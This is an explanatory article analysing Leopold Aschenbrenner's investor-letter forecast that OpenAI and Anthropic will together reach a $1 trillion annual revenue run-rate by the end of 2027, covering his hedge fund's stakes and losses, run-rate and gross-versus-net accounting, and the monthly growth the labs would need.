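# Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI labs will reach $1 trillion in annual revenue run-rate by the end of 2027

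## The letter and what it forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now manages Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests on the view that AI will improve very fast. In a letter to the fund's investors dated 24 November 2026, he forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading AI labs will together have a revenue run-rate of more than $1 trillion. These labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models and sell access to them, chiefly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. A run-rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year.

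A trillion dollars is almost seven times the two companies' current combined run-rate, which the news site Implicator.ai puts at about $149 billion. The site calculates that they would have to grow by about 14.6% a month to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner thinks they will, mainly because he expects AI to take over much of the work of improving AI, and expects this to fit about three years of progress into 2027.

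### Aschenbrenner and his fund

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on "superalignment", the problem of keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, according to *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That June he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. According to The Free Press, he meant it to warn Americans of the gravest national security challenge since the atomic bomb. Much of the argument rested on two trends. The computing power that labs put into training was growing roughly threefold a year, and algorithms were getting more efficient at about the same pace. Multiplied together and extended forward, these trends implied that by 2027 AI would be able to do all of Aschenbrenner's job and his friends' jobs.

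The essay is a large part of why investors pay attention to the letter. Dubach (2026) found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had substantial support, while the political changes Aschenbrenner expected had mostly not happened or had reversed. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026), counts among the successes a prediction that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027.

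That record is good, but it mostly covers forecasts of what companies would build and spend. Aschenbrenner's view of what customers will pay for has changed somewhat. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised his 2024 essay as predicting that AI products would become the biggest source of revenue for America's largest corporations. In the 2026 letter, the money goes to the labs and about 400 of the S&P 500 companies end up worth very little, according to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal.

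He launched the fund in November 2024 with just over $100 million. 晓静 (2026) reports in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, written for the Chinese technology company Tencent, that the fund held more than $4 billion at the start of 2026 and close to $40 billion by the end of June. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and a friend of Aschenbrenner's, described the fund to Fortune (2025) as a "theory of change", a way to get people in finance to listen by betting money on a view of the future. Critics quoted in the same profile wondered whether it was simply a way to profit from dubious prophecy.

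*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, after its bets on AI stocks with borrowed money went wrong in July and it sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September because it had gained 439% in the first half.

Aschenbrenner has a lot at stake in the forecast. His fund first bought into Anthropic in early 2025, at a valuation of about $60 billion, and 晓静 reports that the investment had risen about 14.8 times at Anthropic's IPO price. Anthropic was the fund's largest private holding until the IPO, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, and 虎嗅网 puts the stake at about $5 billion. Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's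 chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Aschenbrenner would still have a financial interest in the labs' success if he sold the Anthropic shares. Most of the fund's other money is in memory chip makers and companies that rent out computing capacity, which sell directly or indirectly to the labs. 凤凰网 reports that the investor Gavin Baker, who praised the letter, pointed out that all of these bets depend on a few leading labs keeping the market to themselves and their prices high.

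Aschenbrenner was writing to investors who had just lost 65% in a quarter, and he had good reason to want to keep them. They needed to hear why the same bets would pay off next year, and the trillion-dollar forecast is a central part of his explanation. This doesn't show that he is insincere. He published the core of his view five months before he had a fund, and he has kept to it despite the loss.

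### How the letter became public

The letter is the fund's fifth and runs to 167 pages. The Wall Street Journal, which had reviewed it, broke the news of the third-quarter loss on 25 November. Dina, citing Business Insider, writes that a stock analyst later posted the full text online. According to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026), the letter had been circulating among investors since Friday 27 November and drew wider attention over the weekend after a summary spread on X. Elon Musk joked there that the fund should put "lacking" before its name. Some hours later he added that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots, but that an investor on such a volatile curve has to get the timing right.

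The first news was about the fund's losses, and the revenue forecast reached most readers through summaries. Aschenbrenner also seems to have been careless with some facts in the letter. The website FourWeekMBA, whose findings 凤凰网 relays, compared figures in the letter with company filings. Aschenbrenner writes that Anthropic has more than $200 billion in cash, but its filing shows $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. Anthropic went public after that date, so the sale of shares may explain part of the gap. He also writes that the chipmaker Nvidia guarantees at least $4.9 billion of revenue to Sharon AI, a computing company. Sharon AI's filing gives the figure as "up to" $4.88 billion, conditional on delivery and on how long the equipment runs.

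The $1 trillion forecast doesn't use either figure. But both errors make companies in which the fund holds shares look better than they are, and one of those companies, Sharon AI, was the fund's largest disclosed public position at the end of September. The errors are a reason to check the filings wherever the argument relies on a company's numbers.

### Run-rate and revenue

The forecast is about the annualized pace of revenue at one point in time, which people easily misread as the total earned over a year. A company that takes in $10 billion in December has a run-rate of $120 billion, whatever it earned in the other eleven months. If its monthly revenue had climbed evenly from $1 billion in January, it would have earned $66 billion over the year, a little over half the run-rate. The faster a company grows, the wider the gap between its run-rate and its revenue for the year.

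Applied to the forecast, a run-rate of $1 trillion at the end of 2027 requires the labs to take in about $83 billion in December of that year. It does not require them to earn $1 trillion during 2027. To see how far apart the two are, start the labs at a combined run-rate of $200 billion at the end of December 2026 (a round figure, chosen for illustration) and let them grow by the same percentage each month until they reach $1 trillion twelve months later:

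| Month of 2027 | Run-rate | Revenue in the month |
|---|---|---|
| January | $229 billion | $19 billion |
| June | $447 billion | $37 billion |
| December | $1,000 billion | $83 billion |

The twelve months add up to about $530 billion, and more than two thirds of it arrives after June.

The total also depends on when in the year revenue grows. Aschenbrenner expects AI research to speed up during 2027, and if he is right, revenue growth might well come late in the year. If the run-rate had reached only $300 billion by the end of June and then climbed to $1 trillion by the end of December, the labs would have earned about $450 billion in the year. Revenue of half a trillion dollars for 2027 would therefore be consistent with the forecast.

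Annual run-rate multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, which treats that month as typical. This weakness makes the forecast easier to meet. A burst of spending in December 2027, for example from a few very large customers, would count twelve times over even if it had ended by February. Aschenbrenner's forecast does not require the labs to sustain that level.

### What exactly Aschenbrenner predicted

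In the reported versions of the letter, Aschenbrenner forecasts that the labs' combined annual revenue run-rate will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He forecasts less firmly that Anthropic's share will be "many hundreds of billions", with the company "plausibly approaching $1T on its own".

The $1 trillion total almost certainly covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. 凤凰网 and 虎嗅网 both name just those two companies. 晓静's article is less clear. Its text gives the combined figure for "OpenAI、Anthropic等" frontier labs, where 等 usually means "and others" but can also simply close a list. However, the article's caption to a chart from the letter gives the trillion as the total for Anthropic and OpenAI. This narrow definition makes the forecast harder to meet, because including Google's AI business or the Chinese labs would add their revenue to the total.

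According to 虎嗅网, the letter's base case for Anthropic alone is a run-rate of $600 billion to $780 billion at the end of 2027. This would fit "many hundreds of billions", but the article needs some care because it contains mistakes. It is a list of fifty of Aschenbrenner's boldest claims, reposted from the messaging app WeChat. It gives his birth year as 1999 but his age in November 2026 as 25. One entry describes 50,000 employees of the labs each generating $20 million in revenue, and compares this with Apple's revenue per employee. In 晓静's account, the 50,000 are customers who each spend $20 million a year on Claude, and a later entry in the 虎嗅网 list also describes them that way.

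Anthropic's valuation offers a rough check on the reported range of $600 billion to $780 billion. 凤凰网 reports that the valuation is about 9.3 times Anthropic's 2027 revenue on stockbrokers' estimates, but less than twice its revenue on Aschenbrenner's. If he had in mind a valuation near $1.28 trillion, Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading, his revenue figure must be above $640 billion, which is within the reported range. A lower valuation, such as one at the flotation price, would lower that minimum, so the check is far from proof, but it makes another mistake in the reported range unlikely.

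Aschenbrenner's forecast of "more than $1 trillion" is probably below his best guess. The letter also contains what he calls a naive model, a curve fitted to past AI progress and revenue. 凤凰网 reports that, if 2027 brings three years of progress, the curve gives the two companies a combined $6.3 trillion, or about $2 trillion after an allowance for the time businesses take to adopt new tools. The headline forecast is about half the lower figure. He seems to have picked a number that he thinks the labs will easily exceed but that would still astonish most of his readers.

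It is hard to tell how confident Aschenbrenner is in the $1 trillion forecast, because the reported versions of the letter give no range or probability for it. The closest thing to a probability is a remark, quoted by 凤凰网, that in a year either the fund or the market will look very embarrassed. He does give a range for technical progress. According to 晓静, the fund's internal model projects that 2027 will bring two to six years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, with a median of three.

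The forecast is worded confidently, but no one can score it because it gives no probability. A forecaster who thought the claim 90% likely and one who thought it 55% likely could both have written that sentence, and they should lose very different amounts of credit if it proves false. A near miss would also be hard to judge. If the two labs reached $900 billion in December 2027, Aschenbrenner would be wrong as worded, but he would have come far closer than the professional investors who, by his tally, expect Anthropic to be at $120 billion to $200 billion by then.

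## What the labs' revenue figures count

Implicator.ai's base of $149 billion combines Anthropic's run-rate of about $81 billion on 31 October 2026 with OpenAI's of about $68 billion on 30 September. These seem to be the latest figures for either company. Anthropic is legally answerable for its figure because it published it in a filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's figure comes from press reports of the number investors were using, and OpenAI's usual way of counting gives only about $50 billion for the same date.

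The base is therefore an estimate. Other defensible ways of adding up the same two companies give anything from $125 billion to $157 billion.

### Why OpenAI has two figures for September

At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run-rate was nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) corrected this to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Revenue in September Was Lower Than Previously Reported* (2026) gives the higher figure as $68 billion. The higher and lower figures differ in how they treat sales that OpenAI makes through other companies. Technology shares fell on the day of the correction, although OpenAI's business had not changed.

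Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that already runs their software. The provider collects the money and keeps a cut. A lab that reports gross revenue counts everything the customer paid and lists the cut as an expense, while a lab that reports net revenue counts only the part that reaches it. Anthropic reports these sales gross, and OpenAI reports certain partner sales net.

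The cut is known for Anthropic, at least as an average. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, relays what Reuters found in a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus. In 2025 about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, and Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution. That is about 16 cents on the dollar. A $100 sale on those terms looks like this under each method:

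| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays the cloud provider | $100 | $100 |
| Lab records as revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Lab records as expense for the provider's cut | $16 | $0 |
| Left for the lab before its other costs | $84 | $84 |

The lab ends up with the same money either way. Both companies' methods comply with US accounting rules, which let a company record the full price if it is the main party to the sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, says which company is the main party depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic argues that it sets the price and provides the service, so the full amount is its revenue.

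OpenAI disagrees. 龙 cites a June Reuters report that OpenAI had told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. The $351 million was 7.6% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the same proportion of an $81 billion run-rate is about $6 billion. So "billions" is fair, but Anthropic's run-rate would still be around $75 billion if it reported net. The effect may have grown since 2025, because the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon and Google rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025.

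Switching methods changes OpenAI's figure far more. Counting gross raises it from $50 billion to $68 billion, an increase of 36%. OpenAI's partners must keep a much larger share of what customers pay than Anthropic's do. If they kept 16 cents on the dollar, as Anthropic's do, the $18 billion difference would require about $112 billion of partner sales, which is more than OpenAI's whole revenue on either count. If they kept half, $36 billion of partner sales would explain the difference, and if they kept four fifths, $22.5 billion would.

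The $68 billion may instead be too high. It was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. Citing a Bloomberg report of 10 October, 董 writes in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* that investors who tried the conversion concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. The $50 billion figure is more certain, but the $68 billion is the better one to add to Anthropic's $81 billion because it is meant to measure the same thing.

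Mixing the two methods can suggest growth or stagnation that never happened. OpenAI expects to reach a run-rate of $70 billion by the end of December. International Business Times describes that as 40% above September, so it must be a net figure, to be compared with September's $50 billion. Comparing it with September's $68 billion would wrongly suggest that revenue was barely growing. In late August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, put OpenAI at just over $40 billion. Comparing that with the $68 billion would be the opposite mistake, and would suggest that OpenAI had grown by about 70% in five weeks.

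### Other ways to add up the base

The difference in dates matters less than the difference in accounting. Implicator.ai adds a September figure for OpenAI to an October figure, which leaves out whatever OpenAI gained in October. If OpenAI is growing evenly towards its December target, its run-rate on 31 October was about $56 billion net, or about $76 billion gross if partner sales kept pace.

| What is added up | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
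|---|---|---|---|
| Implicator.ai's base | $81 billion | $68 billion | $149 billion |
| Both gross, on 30 September | $71 billion | $68 billion | $139 billion |
| Both gross, on 31 October | $81 billion | $76 billion (projected) | $157 billion |
| Each by its own method, latest figures | $81 billion | $50 billion | $131 billion |
| Both net, latest figures | $75 billion (estimated) | $50 billion | $125 billion |

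Implicator.ai's figure is near the top of this range and is probably a little low for the end of October. Each company's own figures give a starting point of $131 billion, from which the labs would have to grow revenue 7.6-fold to reach $1 trillion, compared with 6.4-fold from $157 billion.

Whether revenue is counted gross or net matters more for the target than for the base. In the reported versions of the letter, Aschenbrenner doesn't specify which he means by $1 trillion. Cloud partners keep about $24 billion of the $149 billion. If that proportion held until the end of 2027, a gross run-rate of $1 trillion would be about $840 billion net, and the forecast would be right only if revenue is counted gross. If OpenAI keeps reporting net, adding the two companies' published figures in January 2028 will give a total between the gross and net figures.

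### Anthropic's run-rate and how it is calculated

Anthropic has announced its run-rate often enough to give a fairly good record. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, collected the statements it made between February and May, mostly in announcements of new funding. The July figure comes from press reports. The last two figures come from the second amendment (S-1/A) to Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the regulator before selling shares to the public.

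| Date | Anthropic's run-rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic, looking back in April |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic |
| 6 April 2026 | above $30 billion | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | above $47 billion | Anthropic |
| End of July 2026 | about $65 billion | Press reports |
| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | Implied by the S-1/A |
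| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | S-1/A |

The entries were obtained in different ways. For April and May, Anthropic announced that it had passed a round number, so the true level was somewhat higher. It also chose when to make those announcements, and companies raising money tend to choose good moments. The September figure was calculated by subtracting $10 billion from October's, because Anthropic reported that difference between the two months, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news brief. Only the October figure is tied to a date that Anthropic did not pick for its news value. The company left that figure blank in its first amendment, on 2 November, and filled it in eight days later.

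To calculate its run-rate, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of spending by usage-based customers by 13, which covers 364 days, then adds one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, so the result does not depend on how many weekends fall in a month.

This matches a description that Reuters Breakingviews published in May, citing an unnamed source, and that Willison (2026) quoted at the time. Anthropic seems to have used the same formula since at least then, so its figures from May to October should be comparable. There seems to be no public formula for OpenAI's run-rate, which matters because companies have a lot of freedom in how they calculate it. According to 董, some scale up a month's or a quarter's revenue to a full year, while others add up the value of contracts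 for the next twelve months.

As with any run-rate, a short burst of spending counts many times over. If the whole October increase of $10 billion came from customers who pay by usage, they spent only about $770 million more in the four weeks to 31 October than in the four weeks to 30 September. A handful of large customers starting big projects could account for much of the extra $770 million.

Anthropic attaches several warnings to its run-rate revenue figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that the figure rests on internal data that no outsider has verified, and that it is neither revenue under US accounting rules nor a forecast. Ehsan adds that it can include money from customers who Anthropic later finds have broken its usage policies, and that it can fluctuate around holidays.

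The warning about holidays applies to Aschenbrenner's deadline, because a run-rate for 31 December 2027 would cover usage from 4 to 31 December, including Christmas. If usage halved in the last of those four weeks, the usage-based part of the run-rate would be an eighth lower than in a normal month. The labs could have a run-rate of $1 trillion in mid-December and report less than $900 billion two weeks later. AI agents that work without supervision keep running over Christmas, so the real dip may be smaller, but it could still decide a close result.

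Anthropic also warns that its run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply. This is weak evidence about 2027, because companies that sell shares to the public have strong legal reasons to warn of every way growth could disappoint.

### Checking the run-rate against recognised revenue

Anthropic's accounts can be used to test the run-rate. On 14 October the company told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The first amendment to its S-1 replaced this with $16.956 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This is GAAP revenue, meaning revenue recognised over the period under US accounting rules. Four such quarters would total $67.8 billion, or about $67 billion using the preliminary figure.

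That is $13 billion below the October run-rate, mostly because Anthropic was smaller from July to September than at the end of October.

A closer test rebuilds the quarter's revenue from the run-rates. A run-rate at the end of a month is roughly that month's revenue times twelve, so July's $65 billion implies about $5.4 billion in revenue that month, and September's $71 billion implies about $5.9 billion. If August was halfway between, at about $5.7 billion, the three months total $17.0 billion, close to the $16.96 billion Anthropic recognised.

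The two figures match very closely, so the run-rate probably doesn't include much revenue that never appears in the accounts. The match isn't independent proof, since both numbers come from Anthropic and the quarterly accounts are unaudited. But the technology analyst Evans (2026) pointed out in the spring that making up the revenue, as some people suspected, would be securities fraud and that the filings would soon expose it.

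OpenAI's figures allow only a rougher test. 董 reports that OpenAI expects actual revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, half its expected run-rate at the end of the year. Its known net run-rates are about $21 billion at the end of 2025 (the two labs' combined $30 billion less Anthropic's $9 billion), a little over $30 billion in late May, $50 billion in September and a planned $70 billion in December. If the run-rate grew steadily between those points, OpenAI would take in about $38 billion over the year. That is close enough to $35 billion to suggest that the net figures are sound, but there is no similar check on the $68 billion.

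### What the base leaves out

The base covers two companies and leaves out Google, xAI, Meta, and Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Some of these have little AI revenue to add so far. Evans wrote in the spring that Meta was only then setting up a group to sell to businesses, and that xAI was renting its spare computing capacity to Anthropic.

Google is the largest omission, and its AI revenue is hard to isolate. Much of Gemini's revenue presumably comes from advertising or from subscriptions that include other products. Google's cloud business grew 103% in its latest results, according to Ehsan, but that business also rents computing power to Anthropic and resells Anthropic's models.

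You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that revenue across the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. They put OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $105 billion in August, just over half. If the two labs' share has stayed the same, the whole market was at about $250 billion by the end of October, using each lab's own method of counting revenue. Market revenue would then need to grow only fourfold to reach $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner's forecast covers only the labs, so quoting it as a claim about "AI revenue" makes it sound much less bold than it is.

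Wider totals can also count the same money twice. Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant for $30 a month and spends $20 of that on Claude. Customers have paid $30, but the two companies together record $50 of revenue. Estimates of the market's size can differ greatly depending on whether they subtract the $20.

The same problem arises with the cloud providers, on a much larger scale. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models. Anthropic in turn has committed to pay them at least $269 billion for computing. Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter alone, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Most of this is presumably payment for computing capacity, from money that OpenAI has already counted as revenue from its own customers or raised from investors.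 *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings which found that about 70% of its AI revenue depended on OpenAI. Adding Microsoft's AI revenue to the labs' would mostly add the same money again.

The $149 billion base largely avoids this double counting. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to resell the other's models, so the total includes a customer's payment for Claude or GPT only once, even when it arrives through Amazon or Microsoft. It also includes the $20 the start-up pays Anthropic only once, and excludes the $10 the start-up keeps.

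## The growth required and how much of it OpenAI must supply

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate of $149 billion at the end of October 2026. To reach $1 trillion by the end of December 2027, they would have to grow by 14.6% a month for fourteen months. That is only slightly faster than their recent pace, which Implicator.ai puts at 13.7%, but most of that pace comes from one exceptional quarter at OpenAI, whose revenue has hardly grown since.

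The letter seems to depend much less on OpenAI, because Anthropic supplies 60% to 78% of the trillion dollars in its reported base case. To supply that much, Anthropic would have to grow at least twice as fast as it did from August to October.

### How fast the labs have to grow

A trillion dollars is 6.71 times $149 billion. Compound growth multiplies the run-rate by the same factor every month, so the labs need the factor that gives 6.71 when applied fourteen times. That is the fourteenth root:

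(1,000 ÷ 149)^(1/14) = 1.146

At 14.6% a month, revenue doubles about every five months and grows 5.1-fold in a year. According to 虎嗅网, the letter puts lab revenue growth at about fourfold a year. That rate, equal to 12.2% a month, would take the two labs to about $750 billion by the end of 2027, short of the forecast $1 trillion.

The required rate depends somewhat on the base. These are the rates calculated from four ways of adding up the two companies:

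| Starting point | Combined run-rate | Months left | Growth needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicator.ai's base | $149 billion | 14 | 14.6% |
| Both gross, on 30 September | $139 billion | 15 | 14.1% |
| Each by its own method, latest figures | $131 billion | 14 | 15.6% |
| Both net, latest figures | $125 billion | 14 | 16.0% |

The last two rates are slightly too high if Aschenbrenner means gross revenue, because they are calculated from a base that is at least partly net to a gross target. Still, the range is narrow enough that choosing a different base doesn't make the forecast look easy or absurd.

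Small differences in the monthly growth rate compound, however. One extra percentage point a month makes the labs' revenue about 13% higher after fourteen months. If they grew 13.7% a month instead of 14.6%, they would end 2027 at a run-rate of about $900 billion.

The required growth rate depends more on the deadline than on the labs' starting revenue. With three more months, until the end of March 2028, the labs could reach $1 trillion by growing just under 12% a month. Aschenbrenner could therefore be roughly right about how fast AI revenue will grow and still be wrong about the date.

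### What the path looks like

Steady growth from $149 billion at 14.6% a month gives these calculated figures:

| Date | Combined run-rate | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | $149 billion | |
| 31 December 2026 | $196 billion | $47 billion |
| 31 March 2027 | $294 billion | $98 billion |
| 30 June 2027 | $442 billion | $148 billion |
| 30 September 2027 | $665 billion | $223 billion |
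| 31 December 2027 | $1,000 billion | $335 billion |

The labs would add $335 billion in the final quarter of 2027, more than twice their run-rate today, including about $127 billion in December alone. At the end of June their run-rate would be $442 billion, still less than half the target, so a reader checking the forecast then could reasonably wonder how the labs could more than double it in six months.

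Aschenbrenner expects AI progress to speed up during 2027, so he could accept a slow start without giving up the forecast. But the labs would then have to grow much faster for the rest of the year. If the two labs grew by 10% a month until the end of June, they would reach about $320 billion. They would then need to grow by 21% a month for the remaining six months to reach $1 trillion.

He could therefore stay optimistic after almost any shortfall in the first half of 2027 by saying that the acceleration is still to come. The required growth rate measures how much acceleration that explanation needs. For example, if the labs are at $350 billion at the end of June, they need to grow 19% a month for the rest of the year. If they are at $250 billion, they need to grow 26% a month.

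### How fast Anthropic has been growing

Implicator.ai's figure of 7.6% a month for Anthropic is the compound growth rate between about $65 billion at the end of July and about $81 billion at the end of October, an increase of 24.6% in three months.

This average hides two quite different periods. Anthropic grew from $65 billion to about $71 billion in August and September together, or 4.5% a month. Then it grew by 14% in October. Someone who starts the clock at the end of 2025, when the run-rate was about $9 billion, gets about 25% a month. Extended to the end of 2027, these rates lead to very different places:

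| Period used | Growth per month | Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2027 if it continued |
|---|---|---|
| August and September 2026 | 4.5% | $150 billion |
| August to October 2026 | 7.6% | $226 billion |
| October 2026 | 14.1% | $512 billion |
| January to October 2026 | 24.6% | $1,756 billion |

If Anthropic kept growing at its average monthly rate for 2026 so far, it alone would pass $1 trillion. But that average mostly reflects the first half of the year. You and Bye note that Anthropic more than tripled its run-rate in the first quarter, which requires average growth of at least 44% a month. Growth averaged 33% a month from the end of 2025 to the end of July, and has averaged 7.6% since then. After slowing this much, Anthropic is unlikely to return to its 2026 average without some new cause.

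October's 14% may mean that growth is picking up again after a weak summer, or it may be one good month after two bad ones. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell which, because the company hasn't published a November figure.

The 7.6% isn't very precise either, because it relies on press reports of Anthropic's run-rate at the end of July, which Mills gives only as "about $65 billion". Anthropic has grown by 8.7% a month since then if that run-rate was $63 billion, and by 6.5% a month if it was $67 billion.

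Recognised revenue makes recent growth look faster. Ehsan calculated that Anthropic's revenue rose by 46.7% from the second quarter to the third, from $11.555 billion to $16.956 billion. That equals 13.6% a month, close to the rate required for the forecast. But a quarter's revenue is the sum of three months, so comparing two quarters roughly compares mid-May with mid-August. Much of the 46.7% came from growth in late spring and early summer, when Anthropic was still expanding quickly.

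In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) had the same difficulty projecting revenue from the S-1. They got $82 billion for next year by carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward, and $193 billion by using the slowest of the eight growth rates they measured in the filing. They concluded that six quarters of history are too few to tell which projection is right.

Anthropic published its October figure twelve days later, which has made the low projection obsolete. If Anthropic stopped growing at the end of October, it would take in about $81 billion in 2027. To take in $193 billion, it would have to grow by about 10% a month from October, which would bring its run-rate to roughly $310 billion at the end of 2027. Even then, OpenAI would have to supply $690 billion for the forecast to come true.

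### OpenAI's third quarter

For OpenAI, Implicator.ai uses a growth rate of 21% a month, which compounds to 77% over the third quarter.

Other reports give somewhat lower figures for that quarter. Mills wrote that OpenAI's run-rate had grown by "more than 70%". Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a figure of 70% for the period from the end of June to the end of September, or 19.3% a month. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report of 50% growth between the second and third quarters, or 14.5% a month. The 50% may compare whole quarters, in which case it covers an earlier period than Friar's figure.

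OpenAI was growing quickly on any of these measures. According to Mills, its sales to businesses more than doubled during the quarter, and it added more consumer revenue in those three months than in all of 2025. But growth was unusually fast that quarter. OpenAI's net run-rate rose from about $21 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, an average of 8.2% a month. A forecast that has OpenAI growing at 21% a month until the end of 2027 assumes that it will keep up the pace of its best quarter of the year.

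Friar's 70% may also explain where the $68 billion in Implicator.ai's base came from. Dina writes, citing The Information, that the figure began as one unnamed investor's estimate, made after Friar's statement. OpenAI's run-rate had passed $40 billion in mid-August, counting some sales through Microsoft, and $40 billion times 1.7 is exactly $68 billion. If the investor calculated it this way, the estimate is too high, because it adds the whole quarter's growth to a figure from the middle of the quarter. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but it is another reason to treat the $68 billion as approximate.

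### Why a blended rate is misleading

Implicator.ai combined the two labs' growth rates into an average, with each lab weighted by its revenue:

(81 × 7.6% + 68 × 21%) ÷ 149 = 13.7%

This answer is correct only for the first month. At these rates Anthropic would add about $6 billion that month and OpenAI about $14 billion, which together is 13.7% of $149 billion. Because OpenAI is growing faster, its share of the total increases each month, so the combined growth rate rises even though neither lab's own growth rate changes.

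If the two labs' combined run-rate grew at a constant 13.7% a month, it would reach about $900 billion after fourteen months and miss the target. If each lab instead grew at its own rate, Anthropic would reach about $226 billion and OpenAI about $981 billion, for a total of about $1.2 trillion. They would pass $1 trillion in November 2027, and by then their combined run-rate would be growing by more than 18% a month.

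On Implicator.ai's own inputs, the labs are growing fast enough to meet the forecast. That shouldn't reassure anyone betting on it, because OpenAI would have to supply most of the growth. Its run-rate would have to increase more than fourteenfold, raising its share of the combined total from 46% to 81% and leaving Anthropic much smaller than OpenAI.

Adding up separate projections also assumes that the labs don't take revenue from each other, but they compete for many of the same business customers. If some of OpenAI's third-quarter growth came from companies that would otherwise have spent more on Claude, then the same shift in spending partly explains both OpenAI's 21% growth and Anthropic's 4.5% in August and September, and the two labs can't both have their best months at once. The reverse may have happened in October, with Anthropic adding $10 billion while OpenAI added very little.

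### OpenAI's fourth quarter

If Anthropic keeps growing at 7.6% a month and reaches $226 billion, OpenAI would have to supply the other $774 billion of the $1 trillion. Starting from $68 billion on 30 September, it would need to grow 17.6% a month for fifteen months.

OpenAI wasn't planning to grow that fast even before its recent trouble. It expected a 40% rise in the fourth quarter, from $50 billion to $70 billion net, which is 11.9% a month. According to Dina, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that sales to businesses would drive most of the increase.

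OpenAI is now far behind that plan. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI ended November with a run-rate of roughly $50 billion. That is about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations.

The 20% figure closely matches the earlier leak, so the two reports probably describe the same plan. If OpenAI had grown at a steady rate from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months, it would have reached about $62.6 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that. To reach $70 billion by the end of the year, OpenAI would now have to grow by 40% in December alone.

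The Journal's sources partly blame OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, which several early testers publicly disliked. Landymore adds that, according to insiders, customers haven't increased their spending. The model can explain only part of the stall, because revenue had been flat since the end of September and OpenAI didn't release the model until mid-November. Competition from Anthropic is the obvious candidate to explain the rest, but the reports don't establish it.

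Two flat months are also too few to establish a trend. Anthropic grew slowly in August and September and then by 14% in October, and OpenAI could recover in the same way. OpenAI told Fortune that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", and a source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it can afford to keep spending on new models and customers. Because the reported figures are rounded, they would also be consistent with a rise from $48 billion to $51 billion, or about 3% a month.

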